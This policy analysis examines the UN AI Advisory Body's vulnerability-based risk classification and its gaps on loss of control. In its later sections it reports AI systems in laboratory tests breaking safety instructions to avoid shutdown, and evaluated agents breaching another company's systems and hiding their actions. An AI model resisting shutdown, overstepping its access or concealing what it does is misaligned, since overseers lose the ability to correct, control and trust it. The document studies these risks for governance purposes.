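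The experts rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor on scales from 1 to 5: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors (such as governments and regulators), users, and "affected stakeholders", who feel the effects of AI without necessarily using it. Users and affected stakeholders had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while infrastructure providers mostly scored 2. Responsibility scores showed nearly the opposite pattern, with general-purpose developers and governance actors at 4 or 5 and affected stakeholders at 2 or 3.

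In the hiring example, the rejected applicant is an affected stakeholder, the employer is a deployer and the software company is a developer. The study therefore distinguishes the person harmed from those who ought to prevent the harm, as the Advisory Body had hoped to do. However, the results are only a starting point for assigning blame. The experts agreed far more about the extremes than about the middle of the scale, reaching consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The researchers also pointed out that evidence could settle many disputes about vulnerability, but that disputes about responsibility are largely about values.

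The experts also rated the vulnerability of 14 economic sectors, and judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. Health care scored 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI, while hotels, farming and the arts generally scored 2 or 3. A ministry could use these ratings, which have no equivalent in Box 4, to decide which sectors to examine first.

Several of the biggest worries were the same in the Delphi study and the Pulse Check. When the Delphi experts chose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most, 27% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 24% concentration of power, and 22% disinformation and influence. All three have close counterparts among the Pulse Check's top four. The results differed most clearly on AI systems themselves. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest severity score in the Delphi study, whereas unintended AI behaviour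 came last in the Pulse Check. The categories don't match exactly, since dangerous capabilities also covered misuse by people. The Delphi study also looked five years ahead, which leaves far more time for things to go wrong than the Pulse Check's 18 months.

The Pulse Check named groups of people but didn't tie them to particular harms. The Delphi study did tie harms to roles, but its "affected stakeholders" category covers most of humanity and doesn't distinguish an applicant with savings from one without. The Delphi sample was also much narrower than the Pulse Check's. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were in Africa. About 68% of the experts were men. African and female respondents to the Pulse Check were especially worried about discrimination, so a more representative Delphi panel might well have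 placed discrimination higher.

### The UN's global risk surveys

In a later survey for its *UN Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) asked a wider range of people about 28 global risks in 2024. The more than 1,100 respondents, from governments, business, civil society and academia, ranked misinformation and disinformation third in importance and AI and other frontier technologies 17th. The gap is partly due to the categories, because the report's definition of the AI risk included inequality and misinformation, which were also listed separately.

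The UN also used "global vulnerability" to mean an important risk for which international institutions were badly prepared, so the term described a weakness in the institutions rather than in the people who might be harmed. It classed AI as a global vulnerability in 2024. For the 2026 edition, the UN surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries and reported that concern about AI and frontier technologies had risen sharply. Respondents ranked them 24th out of 28 for how ready international institutions were to deal with them, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026).

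## Whether the classification can handle risks from the most advanced AI

The experts in the Pulse Check and the Delphi study disagreed about how much to fear AI systems themselves. Whoever is right, Box 4 offers little help with severe risks from the most capable AI systems, known as frontier risks. One is loss of control, where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Another is that AI could help someone make a weapon that kills thousands or millions of people.

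### What the two reports said

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report mentioned AI that nobody can contain and the concern that AI might threaten humanity's survival. It also noted a debate about whether to assess such threats. The interim list of thirty risks included none of this.

Box 4 of the United Nations final report has no entry for loss of control and no heading for humanity as a whole. The nearest entries are spread over three headings.

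| Nearest entry in Box 4 | Heading | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human autonomy | Individuals | It concerns a person's freedom to decide, not whether anyone can stop a system |
| Interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems | Individuals | It treats a danger to whole populations as a matter of personal health |
| Conflict proliferation and escalation | Politics and society | It covers only harm that comes through war or similar conflict |
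| Power concentration | Economy | It suggests people or companies gaining power, not AI systems |
| Stability of financial systems, critical infrastructure and institutions | Economy | It covers the damage, but not an uncontrolled system as the cause |

The oddest entry in "Governing AI for Humanity" groups chemical, biological and nuclear systems with loneliness, although a disease engineered with AI's help could kill millions. An official could also file the disease under terrorism, but nothing in the classification would show that it is worse than a car bomb.

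Later in its risk chapter, "Governing AI for Humanity" acknowledges that control is a problem. It says leading technical experts accept that nobody can fully predict or control the output of many AI models. Box 3, on security, calls on states to keep powerful and potentially autonomous systems away from criminals and terrorists. But the final report mentions extinction only near the end, in a reflection on future institutions. Some people the members consulted expected boundless opportunities, while others feared unemployment, division "and even extinction". The members said they did not know what would happen and had concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".

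### The thresholds for an AI agency

These remarks introduce a discussion of whether the world needs an international AI agency, which the Secretary-General had asked the members to consider. They did not recommend one for the time being. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they thought, states might need an institution that could monitor AI, verify compliance with rules and enforce them. They suggested three possible thresholds for creating it:

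- the prospect that somebody will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", which the members said was not present in the AI of 2024

The members drew partly on the history of other dangerous technologies. In the 1970s, for example, biologists matched the containment for each gene-splicing experiment to its estimated risk, and essentially ruled out some experiments they could not be sure of containing. The members thought AI research might one day need a similar "red line". They were more doubtful about copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.

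They also warned that, because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. A threshold such as signs of superintelligence could have this problem, since the signs might appear only shortly before the danger does. The members suggested a "watching brief", in which experts would keep looking out for trouble and the proposed scientific panel might commission research. This is sensible, but they didn't say how likely an uncontrollable system had to be before it counted as a "prospect", or who should announce that the world had reached a threshold.

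All three thresholds describe AI systems, and none mentions who would be harmed. When the members had to say what would justify a much stronger institution, they went back to looking at the technology, the perspective they had chosen not to use in Box 4.

### The objection about harm to everyone

One could argue from this that the vulnerability-based classification is badly suited to frontier risks:

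1. Sorting risks by victim draws attention to harms that single somebody out, such as harms to children.
2. Loss of control could harm everyone, so it singles nobody out.
3. Box 4 has no measure of severity that would give such a harm extra weight.
4. Therefore, a policymaker who relies on Box 4 will probably pay too little attention to loss of control.

The first premise is too strong, because Box 4 includes elections, the financial system and other things that whole populations share. The main problem is that the classification splits a general disaster into separate harms. Suppose an AI system that manages a country's power grid stops responding to its operators. Patients on ventilators are in danger, banks can't process payments and courts have to close. An official could find a place in Box 4 for each of these harms, but not for the fact that they have one cause and happen together,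 which makes recovery so hard.

The third premise is right, although a measure of severity would not settle much by itself. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll would be 8 million deaths, enough to put it near the top of any list of risks. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these probabilities. Still, an official who had to estimate severity would have to think about the worst case, which Box 4 does not require.

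The list is open-ended, so the Advisory Body or its successors could add loss of control. But the members had already revised the list once without adding it, although they had heard people talk about extinction in their own consultations. A new entry would also have the same standing as every other entry.

A heading for "everyone" would improve the classification. Some respondents to the Pulse Check effectively proposed one, since "everyone" is among the keywords in the word cloud of whom AI might harm. The heading would make it clear to governments that some risks concern more than one ministry or one group of campaigners. It would also raise the question of whether "everyone" includes people who are not yet born. In their conclusion, the members said that the world should not pass the risks of AI on to future generations, but Box 4 has no entry for them. However, knowing that "everyone,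 everywhere" is at risk gives policymakers very little of an agenda, so they also have to ask what could go wrong and who can prevent it.

One reply uses the disaster researchers' sense of vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas applied vulnerability analysis to extinction risk in 2018, so the size of a disaster doesn't rule the method out. In the power grid example, the hazard is the AI system that ignores its operators. The country is more vulnerable if it has no manual controls, no spare capacity and only one supplier. It can reduce all of these weaknesses without knowing exactly how the system might fail. On this reading, the entries for technological dependency, power concentration and critical infrastructure do cover loss of control, because they describe conditions that would make it more damaging.

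This reply partly defends Box 4, but the comparison with natural disasters has a limit. Unlike a flood, a sufficiently capable AI system might seek out and exploit the weaknesses in a country's defences, in which case reducing vulnerability would be no substitute for controlling the hazard. And if a disaster killed everyone, differences in vulnerability and plans for recovery would no longer matter.

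### Critics who wanted more on extreme risks

The Advisory Body heard a version of this objection before it wrote Box 4. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, 17 people at the University of Oxford and New York University, writing in a personal capacity, complained that the interim report's list "conspicuously omits" existential risk. They also thought the paragraph that did mention the risk invited doubt, because it presented the threat as other people's concern, called it merely possible, and then brought up the debate over assessing it.

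The signatories wanted the members to adopt the precautionary principle, using wording from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to delay cost-effective prevention where damage could be serious or irreversible. Failing that, the signatories wanted the members to at least accept that extremely severe and irreversible outcomes call for more caution than others. They also proposed exercises in which states would rehearse an AI crisis, and agreements in advance on what to do if AI passed certain levels of capability.

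The more modest request would have been easy to meet with a sentence or two and no forecast. In the final report, the members came close to the precautionary argument when they warned against waiting, but they applied it to whether to create an agency, not to the classification.

The signatories also thought that future AI systems might have moral standing, for instance because they could suffer, and asked the members to include the mistreatment of such systems among the risks. Box 4 has no entry for this or for animals. Even if the suggestion is premature, it points to a difficulty in classifying risks by victim, because one must first decide who can be a victim.

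Other critics thought that the UN was the wrong place to study frontier risks in depth. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment think tank and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommended two separate reports. The UN would cover a wide range of AI issues every few years and involve governments closely so that they would accept the findings. A smaller body of independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year.

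Their reasoning was mostly practical. Many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its most extreme dangers, and might not support a UN process that seemed to put those dangers first. But if the UN tried to please everyone, its treatment of advanced AI could become slow and diluted. Much of the best evidence also belongs to private companies or appears outside peer-reviewed journals, which makes it awkward to use in a traditional intergovernmental report.

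If Pouget and colleagues are right, the gap in Box 4 is less serious, because a broad UN list doesn't need to cover everything a specialised assessment would. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the British-led project they wanted to continue, now provides much of that assessment. But the members didn't refer readers of Box 4 to any such assessment, and an official with only the UN's list would not know that something is missing.

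Some of the same people later hoped for more from the UN. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the new Scientific Panel have a working group on capabilities and risks, which could try to agree on a definition of risk that includes malicious use, malfunction and loss of control, and on thresholds for judging it. These categories describe how harm comes about and would have filled the gap in Box 4.

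The most impatient critics want the UN to address artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly, meaning roughly AI that can handle almost any intellectual task. *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, argued that the Scientific Panel's mandate was too broad and that AGI should be its main focus. It backed proposals from an expert group set up by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a nonprofit body. The proposals include a global observatory, international certification, a dedicated agency and an emergency session of the General Assembly.

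The piece describes AGI as AI that will pursue goals beyond human control, so it assumes the danger instead of arguing for it. The Scientific Panel also did not neglect the subject as the author feared, since it devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control five months later.

### The case for concentrating on the near term

The Advisory Body had decent reasons for its choice. There were documented cases of biased programs and intrusive surveillance, but none of AI causing an extinction. The 39 members also had to produce a text that most of them could accept, for governments with very different priorities. A heading for extinction might have dominated discussion of the report, and people already harmed by AI would have had reason to feel overlooked.

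The phrase "based on science" doesn't quite justify leaving out loss of control, though. The title of Box 4 refers to "existing or potential vulnerability", and its examples include neurotechnology and "autonomous trials", which were not yet common problems in 2024. It would have been consistent to list loss of control too, with a note that experts disagree about it.

A lack of evidence also doesn't show that a risk is small. It is a good reason not to estimate the chance of extinction, but since the report's list contains no numbers, it is a poor reason to leave extinction off the list.

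### The Scientific Panel's findings in 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has gone further than the Advisory Body. Its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains. Most of the discussion of loss of control is in the domain on security, systems and the environment, which also covers bias, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The Panel returned to loss of control in a separate discussion of AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision. It cited *Governing AI for Humanity* in support of the UN's role in dealing with global risks.

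The Panel divided risks into domains by subject rather than by victim, but within those domains it described vulnerability more precisely than the Advisory Body had. For example, it explained that the global South is especially exposed to security risks because it relies on foreign software, has fewer means of limiting damage, and lacks the data that would make AI work well locally.

The Scientific Panel found that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel thought the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophe. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The Advisory Body had given a similar warning in 2024. The Secretary-General told governments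 "do not wait" at the launch (UN News, 2026).

In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on loss of control after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Panel's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), names three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory.

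The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It concluded that stopping this incident did not show that people can reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

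The Advisory Body's approach suits one of the three conditions better than the other two. A permissive environment is a vulnerability, so someone looking for vulnerabilities might well notice it. A misaligned goal and the ability to pursue it are properties of the AI system, and listing potential victims will not reveal them.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that this kind of talk distracts from a more ordinary problem, the conduct of AI companies. They think the agents did what their design and surroundings made likely, and that the people who built, tested and supervised them were at fault. They object that the Panel concentrated on alignment and technical controls and gave too little weight to legal liability. They argue that liability already gives governments grounds to act, without a "scientifically contested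 catastrophic-risk narrative". They also criticize the Panel for reading human motives into the text that agents produce.

They are right that a company should not escape blame by describing its product as uncontrollable, and Box 4, which names no responsible parties, would not help anyone hold it to account. But concern about accountability is compatible with concern about loss of control. The Panel defines loss of control by whether people can stop a system, which does not depend on the system having humanlike motives. Liability also has limits in the worst cases, because a catastrophe could bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. As Tucker and colleagues acknowledge, the Panel had pointed out that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover.

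The Advisory Body's 2024 thresholds include the prospect of uncontrollable systems. Taken literally, that threshold has been reached, because the Scientific Panel found that nobody can be sure of controlling the agents that already exist. A stricter reader could reply that people did stop the incident and that the Panel did not predict anything worse.

The threshold about untraceable systems looks further from being met, since investigators connected the agents to OpenAI. But the Panel's preliminary report warns that agents can cause harm when no identifiable person is supervising them, which makes it harder to decide who should be held responsible.

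Superintelligence is the hardest to judge because the members gave no test for it. The Scientific Panel reported that the best models now answer around 95% of the questions in a PhD-level science test correctly, up from 36% in 2023. A test score can't establish superintelligence on its own, but the members asked only for signs that it was emerging, and those are harder to rule out now than in 2024.

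The Advisory Body left the decision to create an agency to the UN's member states, so reaching a threshold would not create one automatically. The Scientific Panel cannot tell them to create one, because the General Assembly set it up to inform policy without prescribing it. The Panel says most member states lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.
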